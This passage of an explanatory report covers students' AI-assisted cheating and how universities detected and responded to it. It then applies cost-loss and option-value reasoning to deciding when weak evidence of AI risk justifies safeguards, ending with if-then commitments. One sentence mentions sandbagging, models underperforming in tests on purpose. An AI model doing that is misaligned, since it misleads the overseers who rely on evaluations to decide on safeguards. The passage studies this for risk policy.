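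Both estimates describe the second academic year after ChatGPT's release, and cheating has probably grown since. In the American survey, 26% of daily AI users had cheated, compared with 7% of monthly users. Frequent use may lead students to cheat, or students who are inclined to cheat may use AI more often. If frequent use leads even some students to cheat, the growth in use since 2024 will have increased cheating. Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (2026) warned that the American survey's picture may be incomplete for this reason. Chirikov told Kapoor that the survey already felt as if it came "from a past life".

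### Why universities detect so little of it

Proven cases are far rarer. According to The Guardian's *Revealed* (2025), UK universities proved 1.6 cases of AI cheating per 1,000 students in 2022/23 and 5.1 per 1,000 (almost 7,000 cases) in 2023/24. Partial figures for the following year suggested about 7.5 per 1,000. The threefold rise between 2022/23 and 2023/24 could come from more cheating, greater suspicion among markers or better record-keeping, and the count alone is not enough to tell these apart.

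The different measures can be lined up for the same academic year.

| What was counted, 2023/24 | Students | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI for assessed work | UK | 53% |
| Cheating with AI, as students defined it | UK | 22% |
| Knowingly submitting AI content that might not be allowed | US | At least 6% |
| Proven cases of AI cheating | UK | 0.5% |

Taken at face value, the British figures imply one proven case for every 43 students who cheated. If the true rate of cheating was closer to the American one, there would be about one for every 12. Either way, a university that relied on its own misconduct records for early warning would have badly underestimated the problem.

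A test at the University of Reading helps explain why AI-assisted cheating spread. Peter Scarfe and colleagues submitted 33 exam answers written entirely by AI, under invented student names, in five psychology modules without telling the markers. In its summary of the test, *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (Akçapınar, 2026) reports that 94% of the AI submissions went unnoticed and that on average they got higher grades than real students' work. This was one department, and markers elsewhere may be more alert. But the test used unedited AI text, and students who edit theirs should be harder to catch. Newton adds that even markers who suspect AI often lack the confidence to start a misconduct case.

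Good evidence about the amount of cheating arrived late. Scarfe and colleagues published their test in June 2024. Newton's estimate and the Guardian's count came out in June 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and the American survey followed in May 2026. A British university that wanted a reliable national estimate before changing its assessments would have waited more than two academic years.

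Not every decision required an estimate of how much cheating was happening. On the day ChatGPT came out, a lecturer could have typed in an essay question and read the answer. This evidence of ChatGPT's ability was enough to show that an unsupervised essay no longer proved much about who had written it. Estimates of cheating mattered more for deciding how much money and disruption a response was worth.

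### Detectors and wrongful accusations

The most common first response among schools was software that tries to detect AI-written text, according to Katsamakas and colleagues. A school can switch on a detector in an afternoon, while new assessments can take a year or more to design and approve.

Early detectors of AI-written text were inaccurate. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that, by the company's own figures, caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If 100 out of 1,000 essays were AI-written, this tool would flag 26 of them along with 81 of the 900 human-written ones, so about three out of four accusations would be false. OpenAI withdrew the tool in July because of its low accuracy.

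Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, launched an AI-writing detector in April 2023 and advertised a false-positive rate below 1%. At that rate, it would flag no more than about nine of the same 900 honest essays. But an honest student who submitted 30 essays during a degree would have a 26% chance of at least one false flag if the rate were exactly 1% and errors were independent. Vanderbilt University, which had put 75,000 papers through Turnitin in 2022, calculated that a 1% error rate would have meant about 750 false flags. It disabled the detector in August 2023.

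Average error rates can also hide large differences between groups. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language test before ChatGPT existed. On average, the detectors classed 61% of these essays as AI-written, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. Such detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the false-positive rate fell to about 12%, so a student writing in a second language could have reduced the risk of a false accusation by using AI.

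Detectors have improved since, and Newton describes them as largely accurate. He still considers the risk of false positives unacceptable, because students can evade the tools and nobody can independently check the result in an individual case. In a plagiarism case, a university can compare the student's essay with the copied source, but an AI detector produces only a score, which an honest student has no obvious way to rebut. Chirikov described a cat-and-mouse game between detectors and "humanizers", services that rewrite AI text to look human. Students who intend to cheat are the most likely to pay for a humanizer, so as these services spread, a growing share of the students whom detectors flag may be innocent.

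Some instructors accused students without using a detector. In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them, although ChatGPT cannot reliably identify its own writing. He withheld grades from much of the class shortly before graduation. The university investigated, cleared several students and said that nobody had failed or missed graduation as a result.

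It is hard to know how often universities wrongly find students guilty of cheating, because they record those findings as proven cases. Many students who are never accused also worry. In the HEPI survey, 53% of students in the 2025 edition and 42% in the 2026 edition said the risk of being accused of cheating put them off using AI. One student told Stephenson and Armstrong about the anxiety of "avoiding certain words in essays". Another had never used AI to write an assignment but worried constantly about detectors.

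Many US universities have since moved away from AI detection software, according to Digital Journal's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026). In Britain, Luckhurst (2026), in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount*, reported that Newcastle and Westminster had joined Southampton in deciding not to renew their Turnitin contracts, and that several other universities were considering it. The contracts cover the whole service, including the plagiarism checker, so doubts about AI detection may be only part of the reason.

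### Lost learning and the worth of grades

Waiting also had drawbacks, because some uses of AI reduced how much students learned. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without help. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this harm. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) likewise found that AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they gained from them.

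Students may not notice that they are learning less. Stephenson and Armstrong describe a study of medical students who practised diagnosis on virtual patients. Those who had an AI tool but no feedback from lecturers scored lowest and were the most confident. Students who had both the tool and the feedback did best. These studies cover all use of AI for study, permitted or not, so a crackdown on cheating would prevent only part of the loss.

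The most detailed evidence on grades comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026), which analysed more than 500,000 grades from 319 courses at a large Texas university between 2018 and 2025. Chirikov used syllabuses published just before ChatGPT's release to calculate the share of each course's tasks that involved writing or coding, which AI does well. He then compared grade changes in courses with more and less of this work. In courses with a high share of these tasks, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points, or about 30% of its 2022 level.

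Better grades could mean that AI helped students learn, or that stronger students had moved into these courses. In either case, grades should have risen whether a course relied on homework or on in-class exams. Chirikov found significantly larger increases where homework carried more weight, which suggests that AI was doing students' work for them. He also checked courses with many oral presentations, where AI is less useful, and found no effect on grades.

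Chirikov's study covers a single university, and grades were rising long before ChatGPT. At Harvard, for example, the share of A grades rose from 24% in 2005 to 60% in 2025. Chirikov's comparison between courses is meant to remove that general trend. He cites research at an Israeli university that also found higher and more tightly bunched grades in courses with take-home assessments.

Honest students probably lose the most from this, because their As are worth less to an employer who cannot tell them from anyone else's. Universities that waited kept issuing these grades for several years and cannot easily correct them now, because they do not know which ones to change.

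### Assessment in 2026

In the latest HEPI survey, 65% of students said AI had greatly changed how their university assessed them, up from 56% a year earlier. The EDU Ledger's *School Districts and Universities Ban AI* (2026) reports that school districts in New York City and Los Angeles have again restricted AI, and that educators are now more concerned with whether students learn to think than with catching AI use. New York had banned a chatbot less than four years earlier, then welcomed AI.

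Bringing back supervised exams is the clearest example of a change that made sense whether or not AI cheating was rising. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many universities moved exams online and let students take them at home without supervision. Newton and Draper note in *Widespread use of summative online unsupervised remote (SOUR) examinations* that cheating in these exams was already high and rose further during the lockdowns. A university that brought back supervision in early 2023 would have benefited even if ChatGPT had soon fallen out of use. Yet The Spectator, describing a report by Newton, said that around three in four UK universities still used remote online exams for marks counting towards a degree, that 70% planned to continue, and that only 10% supervised all such exams online.

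At least one law school has now set a minimum share of "secure" assessment. In Legal Futures' *Law school sets minimum “secure” assessments to combat GenAI*, the school's academics describe this partly as a return to what they did before the pandemic. The change was probably easier because staff already knew how to run such exams.

Supervising an exam may not be enough to prevent cheating if the computers can reach a chatbot. Akçapınar studied 52 students in Turkey who took an invigilated exam on computers in a laboratory. The exam software recorded 23 of them repeatedly breaking the rules, for example by copying questions or switching to another window. Thirteen of the 23 scored 80 or more, while none of the other 29 did. These results do not prove that the students used AI.

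Akçapınar also tried to predict which students would behave this way from their online activity in the first eight weeks of the course. At one setting, the model identified 14 of the 23 and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 29. A more sensitive setting identified 21 but wrongly flagged 14. He suggests using the sensitive setting only to offer help, where a mistake does little harm, and never to discipline students.

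Exams also measure a limited range of skills. Chirikov told Times Higher Education, in *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* (2026), that a wholesale return to them would narrow what universities teach as well as what they test, because a research paper or a software project takes sustained work. But AI can now do much of that work. In *Adapting University Policies for Generative AI* (2025), Beale describes using an AI coding assistant to produce a solution in 8 minutes to a master's project that was supposed to take five months. He thought the solution would easily have passed.

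One option is to let students use any tools and then ask them to explain the result in person. Beale recommends this, along with marking drafts and work logs. Oral questioning is useful however much cheating there is, because it tests whether students understand what they handed in. But it takes a lot of staff time, which may rule it out for courses with hundreds of students. Drafts and logs are a weaker safeguard because AI can write those too.

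Clear rules for each assessment require fewer resources, and they help honest students who are unsure what they may do. Stephenson and Armstrong recommend setting some assessments without AI and others that expect students to use it, much as schools once divided mathematics tests into papers with and without calculators. But universities need a way to enforce the rules. In a small survey of law students cited in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026), 71% said that they did not indicate in their work when they had used AI. Yet Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed procedures at all 140 UK universities and found that they increasingly rely on declarations by students, oral examinations and admissions of guilt, with fewer safeguards for the accused than students' unions might expect.

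There is little direct evidence on which redesigned assessments work best. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* reviewed 22 sources on the problems AI creates for assessment and rated only three as strong. Two were tests of detectors and the third was the European Union's AI law. The case for supervised exams and oral questioning therefore rests mostly on their making it harder for students to use a chatbot unseen, and on Chirikov's finding that grades rose less where homework counted for less.

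### How far the example applies to other risks

AI-assisted cheating was an unusually easy risk to recognise. Individual cases were hard to spot, but anyone could try the chatbots students were using and see whether they could complete assignments. Testing for the abilities behind many other risks may require specialist knowledge or secure facilities.

The harm was also spread in small amounts over millions of people, so researchers could measure it with surveys and grade records, though this took years. It also let institutions learn from one another's mistakes. New York could try a ban for a few months, and Vanderbilt could switch off a detector, without causing a catastrophe if either decision was wrong. Institutions can't use trial and error in this way for a rare event that could kill thousands of people at once.

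Much of the damage can be repaired, at least in principle. Some will last, including the inflated grades already on transcripts and the records of students punished for something they did not do. But a university can still change its exams after three years of poor assessment, and a graduate who never learned to write a good essay can still learn, whereas a developer who publishes a dangerous model cannot take it back.

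The cheating example may be most misleading as a guide to how likely harm is once AI has the ability to assist it. Cheating spread quickly because a very large number of students had a deadline, a reason to want a better grade and little chance of being caught. Very few people want to build a biological weapon, and those who do need materials and laboratory skills as well as advice. Students' rapid uptake of ChatGPT shows how little warning there can be when many people already want to do something and AI makes it easy. It is much weaker evidence about whether a harm will occur at all when few people want to cause it.

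## Calculating when weak evidence justifies action

Anyone deciding on safeguards against a rare but severe harm, such as a biological attack, may have to act when the probability of harm is low. The lowest probability that justifies the safeguards depends on their cost, the size of the harm and how much of it they would prevent. It also depends on whether the decision-maker can learn more and still act usefully later.

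### The basic threshold

Let C be the cost of a mitigation, L the loss if the harm occurs and nobody has acted, p the probability of the harm, and e the share of the loss that the mitigation would prevent. Someone who does nothing expects to lose pL. Someone who acts pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L. Acting is cheaper on average when C + p(1 − e)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

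p > C ÷ (eL)

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent half of a $1 billion loss. It is worth buying if the probability of that loss is above 10 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000), or 2%. At a probability just above 2%, the harm would never occur in about 49 of every 50 such cases, but buying all 50 safeguards would still cost slightly less than the losses they would be expected to prevent. If a measure's other benefits already justify it, as may have been true of supervised exams at some universities, no evidence of the harm is needed.

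The rule comes from weather forecasting. *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting* (Liljas and Murphy, 1994) describes papers from 1919 and 1922 in which Ångström characterised users of forecasts by the ratio of the cost of protection to the value at risk. *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather* (Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues, 2021) traces the rule p > C/L to Thompson in 1952, and its extension, which covers losses that protection only partly prevents, to Murphy in 1976.

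Howard and colleagues also asked nearly 500 firms in and around Dallas and Fort Worth how they would respond to tornado warnings. About 70% of these warnings are false alarms, and the average warned area is 275 times as large as the area a tornado damages, so a tornado hits only about 1 in 900 warned firms. Yet 80% of the firms said they would respond in ways that cost them money. Under the rule, this makes sense if they could lose at least 900 times as much as they spend.

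When a warning gave a 25% chance of a tornado, 19% of firms said they would take costly action, and at 50% just over half would. A probability lets each firm choose its own threshold based on its costs and losses, instead of the single threshold that a yes-or-no warning sets for everyone. The same should be true of AI risk assessments, since a school and a software company have very different amounts to lose from the same model.

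### Waiting for certainty

The basic threshold ignores the option of acting later. Suppose that in a year it will be clear whether the harm is coming. Acting then costs the same, C, but prevents a smaller share of the loss, f. Someone who waits pays nothing if the harm isn't coming. If it is, they pay C and still lose (1 − f)L. Provided that late action is worth its cost, waiting is cheaper on average when:

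p ÷ (1 − p) < C ÷ ((e − f)L)

The left side is the odds of the harm. On the right, C is the money wasted by acting early if no harm was coming, and (e − f)L is the added loss from delay if harm was coming. If early action would prevent 50% of the $1 billion loss and late action would prevent 40%, delay would add $100 million to the loss. With C at $10 million, the critical odds are 10 to 100, so the decision-maker should act now only if the probability of harm is above about 9%.

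If a capability jump makes late action useless, f is zero. There would then be no reason to act late, so waiting amounts to doing nothing and the threshold falls back to 2%.

| Share of the loss that late action prevents (early action prevents 50%) | Act now if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 49% | 50% |
| 45% | 17% |
| 40% | 9% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 0% | 2% |

A jump can therefore justify acting on weaker evidence without making the harm any more likely.

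The 9% threshold assumes that waiting brings certainty. If another year would provide no useful evidence, there is no reason to wait, and the threshold returns to 2%. The 9% threshold also assumes that late action costs no more than early action. If a hurried response cost $50 million, the threshold would drop to just under 7%.

Similarly, in climate policy, waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action, according to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026).

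### What a noisy test changes

More often, the new evidence is a test result that may be wrong. Suppose the decision-maker initially gives a model a 5% chance of causing the harm. A test detects 80% of dangerous models but flags 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be dangerous, and the test would catch 40 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so only 40 of the 135 positive results, or about 30%, would be correct. Of the 865 models that passed, 10, or about 1%, would be dangerous.

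| Evidence | Probability of harm | If late action prevents 40% (threshold 9%) | If late action prevents nothing (threshold 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 5% | Wait | Act |
| Positive result | 30% | Act | Act |
| Negative result | 1% | Wait | Do nothing |

If late action would still help, the decision-maker should wait unless a test comes back positive, and if late action would be useless, they should act unless a test comes back negative. A developer with a good fallback therefore needs tests that can confirm a danger, while a developer with no fallback needs tests that can rule one out. If the result comes at once, the test saves $3 million on average in the first case and $3.7 million in the second, and the developer shouldn't pay more than those amounts for it.

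Even a fairly inaccurate test can justify acting. A positive result would still push the probability of harm above 9%, the threshold for a developer with the fallback, if the test wrongly flagged as many as 42% of harmless models. Relying on a negative result requires a more accurate test. If the test caught only 60% of dangerous models, a model that passed would still have a 2.3% chance of causing the harm, which is too high for a developer with no fallback. Sandbagging, in which models underperform in tests, lowers the detection rate and so undermines negative results far more than positive ones.

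Tests also take time. If there is no fallback, waiting for the result is worthwhile only if the mitigation would still prevent at least 41% of the harm by then. Otherwise, it may be better to act now, run the test anyway and drop the mitigation if the model passes.

Anyone who acts on the positive result will be responding to a false alarm about 70% of the time, the same rate as for American tornado warnings. Acting can be the right policy even if the false alarms reduce people's trust. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith (2004) assumed that people comply with warnings less often after more false alarms, and found that forecasters can then do better by setting the warning threshold above the cost-loss ratio. Their result applies to public warnings about AI, which depend on people's response, but matters less for a developer that can stop its own training run.

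### Option value and irreversible choices

Some choices remove the chance to act on later information. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring $100 million in benefits if the model is safe and a net loss of $500 million if it is not, and that the chance of the bad outcome is 10%. Publishing now would be worth $40 million on average. If the developer could instead wait a year, find out whether the model is safe and publish only if it is, waiting would be worth $72 million on average, even if the delay cut the benefits to $80 million.

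The option value comes from learning while the choice is still open. A developer that waited a year and learned nothing could expect only $22 million from publishing, so $50 million of the $72 million comes from the information. Economists call this $50 million the quasi-option value. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes it from the option value in investment theory, which is the net gain from waiting, here $32 million.

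*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers wild land that people could develop now or later but never restore. It shows that expecting to learn more about the value of preserving the land weakens the case for developing it now, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry showed much the same in 1974 and named it the "irreversibility effect". Both results favour the choice that keeps more options open. For wild land this is preservation, but in other cases the choice that keeps more options open may not be the cautious one.

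The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, for example when firms have to buy equipment that has no other use. The economist Charles Kolstad made a similar point about pollution controls, which a firm cannot quickly get rid of if the pollution turns out to be fairly harmless. Bengio and colleagues warned that AI rules can also be hard to undo.

Suppose the $10 million safeguard became an entrenched rule that cost $100 million before anyone repealed it, whether it was adopted early or late. The threshold for acting now would rise from 9% to 50% where late action still prevents 40% of the harm, and from 2% to 20% where late action prevents none. An expiry date on the rule would lower both thresholds. Publishing a model's weights, however, can't be undone, which clearly favours waiting before publishing them.

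### When expected learning calls for more caution

The prospect of scientists soon knowing more can be a reason for society to take more precautions now, though people sometimes treat it as a reason to wait. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) worked out when it justifies more caution. In their model, people consume a possibly toxic good in two periods, and researchers learn more about its toxicity between the two. Any damage comes in the second period and grows with the total consumed, minus whatever has decayed.

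Better research affects first-period consumption in two opposite ways. People know they can adjust later, which makes them better off on average and lets them consume more now. But because they will respond to the findings, their future depends more on what those findings are, so people who like to save against an uncertain future will want to consume less now.

Gollier and colleagues found that the second effect wins only if "absolute prudence" is more than twice "absolute risk aversion". If v(c) is the value people get from consuming c, the condition is:

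−v‴(c) ÷ v″(c) > 2 × (−v″(c) ÷ v′(c))

Risk aversion measures how much someone dislikes a gamble, and prudence measures how strongly a riskier future motivates them to save. In a common family of value functions, relative risk aversion is a constant, γ. At consumption c, absolute risk aversion is then γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. Someone with γ equal to 1 is indifferent to a gamble with even chances of doubling or halving their consumption, so the condition holds only for people who would accept that gamble.

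It is unclear whether real people meet this test. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and a value of about 30 would be needed to explain the high returns on shares. If γ is above 1, the prospect of better science justifies less caution now, at least when people can reverse their choices. The test also gives a definite answer only for certain value functions, small risks and risks with two possible outcomes.

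The case for caution can be stronger if people cannot undo past consumption. In one simulation with γ equal to 0.5, better information cut the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4, and adding irreversibility cut it to less than 2. With γ equal to 2, better information and irreversibility had opposite effects, and the result depended on how good the information was. The model probably suits harms that build up with use, such as students losing skills, better than one-off decisions, such as releasing an AI system.

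### Models of how fast to adopt AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, after which some sectors cannot switch back. People learn by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster, which is the cost-loss rule in another form.

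In their main example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% initial chance that the technology is disastrous and an average wait of 20 years for such a disaster. They also assume that half of the sectors using it could not switch back, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

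In the model, faster technological progress justifies slower adoption for two reasons. Damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster progress makes a disaster worse. Faster progress also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less. When the damage in a sector is smaller than its output, however, faster progress justifies faster adoption.

These figures depend heavily on how slowly people learn. Under the model's formula, 20 years without a disaster would reduce the 20% only to about 8%, and 40 years to about 3%. If tests could provide the same reassurance in two years, adoption could be much faster. Part of the delay comes from the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the parameters are, and the paper is more useful for the direction of its results than for its dates.

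Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, counting only the interests of those alive today. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but meanwhile people die of disease and old age, which superintelligence might cure. The best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. The longest worthwhile delays come when safety improves fairly slowly, because a short wait is enough if it improves very fast and waiting achieves little if it hardly improves at all.

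### When nobody agrees on the probability

The most common objection to this approach is that a precise threshold is of little use to someone who cannot tell whether the risk is above or below it. Experts' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ widely, and nobody has a record to check them against like the thousands of past forecasts that weather forecasters can compare with what happened.

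Disagreement about the probability of harm doesn't always affect the decision. If estimates range from 3% to 20%, and the threshold for acting is 2% because late action would be useless, every estimate exceeds the threshold and everyone should agree to act. If estimates range from 1% to 20% and the threshold is 9%, the disagreement affects the decision. Checking which case applies takes little effort, and researchers can do it first to learn whether narrowing the estimates would be worthwhile.

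A decision-maker willing to assign weights to the estimates can average them. Expected loss rises linearly with the probability of harm, so for a single decision with no further learning, someone who gives equal weight to estimates of 1% and 20% should act as if the probability were 10.5%. The spread between the estimates matters only for judging how much they might gain from learning more. Critics reply that the weights are as arbitrary as the estimates.

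Robust decision methods are designed to avoid relying on a single probability. One such method, minimax regret, picks the option whose worst possible mistake would cost the least. When probability estimates range from 1% to 20% and late action prevents 40% of the harm, acting now would cost $8.9 million more than waiting if the lowest estimate is right. Waiting would cost $12 million more than acting now if the highest is right. The rule therefore narrowly favours acting now.

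With two options, this rule gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range. If the highest estimate were 15% instead of 20%, the rule would favour waiting. People would therefore have to argue about the most extreme estimate they should take seriously, rather than the best estimate. If they consider every probability from 0 to 100%, the rule favours acting against any harm that is severe enough, however far-fetched. People still need some evidence to set the range.

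Another approach is to look for a policy that meets its goals under every assumption that nobody can rule out. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this approach to a different unknown, how much protection a month of safety research provides. In Gan's scenario, a regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and limit the delay in development to 12 months. No policy can meet both limits unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as the central estimate.

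Gan proposes that a developer first put all its computing power into safety research and then develop at the original pace. Since computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its chips to match the pace that would have taken half of them a year earlier. At the lowest productivity for which Gan can guarantee both promises, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

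The 75% and the central estimate of productivity come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the 8% is not a forecast. The result does show that, for a robust guarantee, the regulator needs a lower limit on how productive safety research is rather than an exact figure, but nobody has measured that limit.

### Extreme losses

When the possible loss is large enough, C ÷ (eL) is close to zero, so the rule justifies acting on almost any probability. If someone values a catastrophe at $1 quadrillion, a $10 million measure that would prevent half of it is worthwhile at a probability of 1 in 50 million. Nobody can tell a probability that small from one a hundred times smaller, so evidence about AI would stop affecting the decision.

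Very large benefits can dominate the calculation in the same way. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence could hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it at once would then increase average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and someone who counts them could reach the opposite conclusion from the same probabilities. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly arguing for haste, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

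One reply is to pay more attention to e, the effect of the measure. Two measures against the same catastrophe share the same L, so we can choose between them by comparing how much of the risk each prevents per dollar. It may also be unclear whether e is positive or negative. If a careful developer pauses and a careless one takes the lead, the pause could increase the risk, and a huge L would then count just as heavily against pausing. This reply helps us choose among measures, but not decide how much society should spend on them in total.

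Another reply is that value may not grow without limit. Acemoglu and Lensman cite work by the economist Charles Jones in which how much AI risk to accept depends crucially on risk aversion and on whether the value of consumption has an upper bound. An upper bound keeps very large benefits from justifying almost any risk. A similar bound on the harm of a catastrophe is harder to justify, because few people think the second four billion deaths would matter less than the first four billion.

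A regulator could also ignore any scenario that lacks some minimum of evidence, such as a test showing that a model can do part of the dangerous task. This keeps far-fetched risks from dominating the calculation, but the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and a fast enough jump in capabilities could make an excluded scenario real before anyone reconsidered it.

### Learning only from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about AI's dangers just by waiting. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that harms come to light only when people use the technology, and that wider use reveals them sooner. In this model, if people can stop using the technology after discovering a harm, the chance to learn is a reason to adopt it faster.

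Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but would do damage of 5 in each if it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without learning, a planner should adopt AI only if the chance that it is harmful is below 20%. If full use in the first period would reveal any harm in time to stop, Gans's payoffs make it worth adopting at any chance up to 32%. (The draft's printed formula gives 46%, but it has a sign error.)

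When people cannot reverse adoption, optimists who would otherwise have adopted AI fully should hold back a little, and pessimists who would have rejected it may want to try some. If researchers can learn in a laboratory instead, there is no reason to adopt AI faster in order to learn.

Both kinds of learning occur with AI. Gans's argument is strongest for problems like student cheating, where early harms are small and people can change course, and it fails for biological attacks.

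A small trial can sometimes provide the information without full adoption. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) argues this for companies deciding whether to adopt AI, since they can learn about their own needs from a pilot and still decide later. The paper also cites a warning that a staged decision counts as an option only if the possible loss is limited and a real decision remains to be made later. A limited release to vetted customers can meet both conditions, but publishing the weights of a smaller model as an experiment might not.

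In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning from use with learning from waiting. They propose that a regulator cap how far a developer may scale up in each period and revise the cap as evidence arrives. The developer may know more than the regulator, and may care less about harm or more about the gains. The cap stops it from going too fast, but lets it go slower because of something it knows, in which case society does at least as well as if the regulator had set the pace.

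Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result across all the ways the developer might learn and all the preferences in their model. The regulator doesn't have to find out what the developer knows, so the policy deals well with secrecy. It only partly solves the problem of disputed probabilities, because the regulator still has to set the cap using its own probability that the technology is dangerous.

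### Costs that fall on other people

The thresholds so far assume that whoever decides bears all the costs and all the harm. People who bear different shares can agree on the evidence and still disagree about what to do. If a developer bears the whole cost of a safeguard but only a tenth of the harm, its threshold rises from 2% to 20%. An official who would take the full blame for a disaster but bears only a tenth of the safeguard's cost would act at 0.2%.

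Competition makes the problem worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts. Each company gains from arriving first, but a catastrophe caused by any of them would hurt them all. In the model, the companies take 18 months when they race and 69 months under the common rule that is best for them jointly, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

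Gan attributes most of the difference to the contest for commercial leadership, though the exact share depends on which of the two causes the calculation removes first. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, again from the AI Futures Project. If the risk at full speed were below about 12%, the model could not explain why the companies race as fast as it assumes. The model therefore explains why companies might go too fast but provides no independent evidence that catastrophe is likely. Gollier and Treich (2003) similarly thought that precaution in general was unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy.

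Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing each sector's use of AI by an amount equal to the expected harm that its firms ignore. If a regulator cannot set a separate tax for each sector, it can let low-risk sectors adopt AI freely and keep it out of the most dangerous ones until the risk looks small enough. A single tax on all sectors may not work, because the firms that could do the most damage to other people may have the least to lose themselves. Their example is a social media company that profits from AI-made disinformation that harms democracy.

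## Early-warning triggers agreed in advance

With an early-warning trigger, a developer names an observation, such as a test score, and the mitigation that will follow, before anyone knows when or whether the observation will come. A developer that waits for a worrying test result will have to argue about how to respond when it has a finished model ready to sell and rivals close behind. Companies publish their triggers and planned mitigations in safety frameworks, which the European Union and California now require the largest AI developers to have.

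### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Such a commitment has the form "if a model has ability X, mitigations Y must be in place", and the developer promises to delay the model if Y isn't ready. People who disagree about how close a danger is, or whether it will ever come, can still agree on what they would do if it came. They can expect safeguards by the time they expect the danger, and little expense beyond some tests before then.

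Suppose the safeguards would cost $10 million. Someone who sees a 5% chance of needing them within three years expects to spend $500,000, plus the cost of the tests. Someone who sees an 80% chance expects to spend $8 million and thinks that well worth it. They can sign the same commitment even though they disagree about the danger, because each expects to pay in proportion to how likely they think it is.

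Agreeing on triggers in advance helps when people disagree about when an ability will arrive, but much less when they disagree about whether it would lead to harm. Someone who thinks hardly any terrorists would use a chatbot, or that a lack of laboratory skill would still stop them, has no reason to accept the safeguards even after a model passes the test. Karnofsky acknowledged that whether a commitment is wise depends on the specifics of the risk.

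Karnofsky also expected such commitments to help developers plan, because a company that knows what it will need can start hiring and building early. His 2026 retrospective, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, puts this first among the original goals: a company that has said it can't safely train a model without certain safeguards has a strong reason to get them ready.

### One trigger from start to finish

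Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. He first describes how the harm could come about, hypothesizing that a model could stand in for an expert adviser, so that many more people could make such weapons. He then picks an ability that this would require, which is advising a malicious person interactively, well enough to give them a substantial chance of success.

The developer then needs a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one at systems that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe and use it. The word "significantly" doesn't specify how much help counts. Karnofsky made the idea more precise by imagining an experiment in which capable non-experts, with moderate time and money, try to make a weapon with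 the model's help, while a control group tries without it. The model would cross the threshold if the group using it had a reasonably high success rate that was also higher than the control group's.

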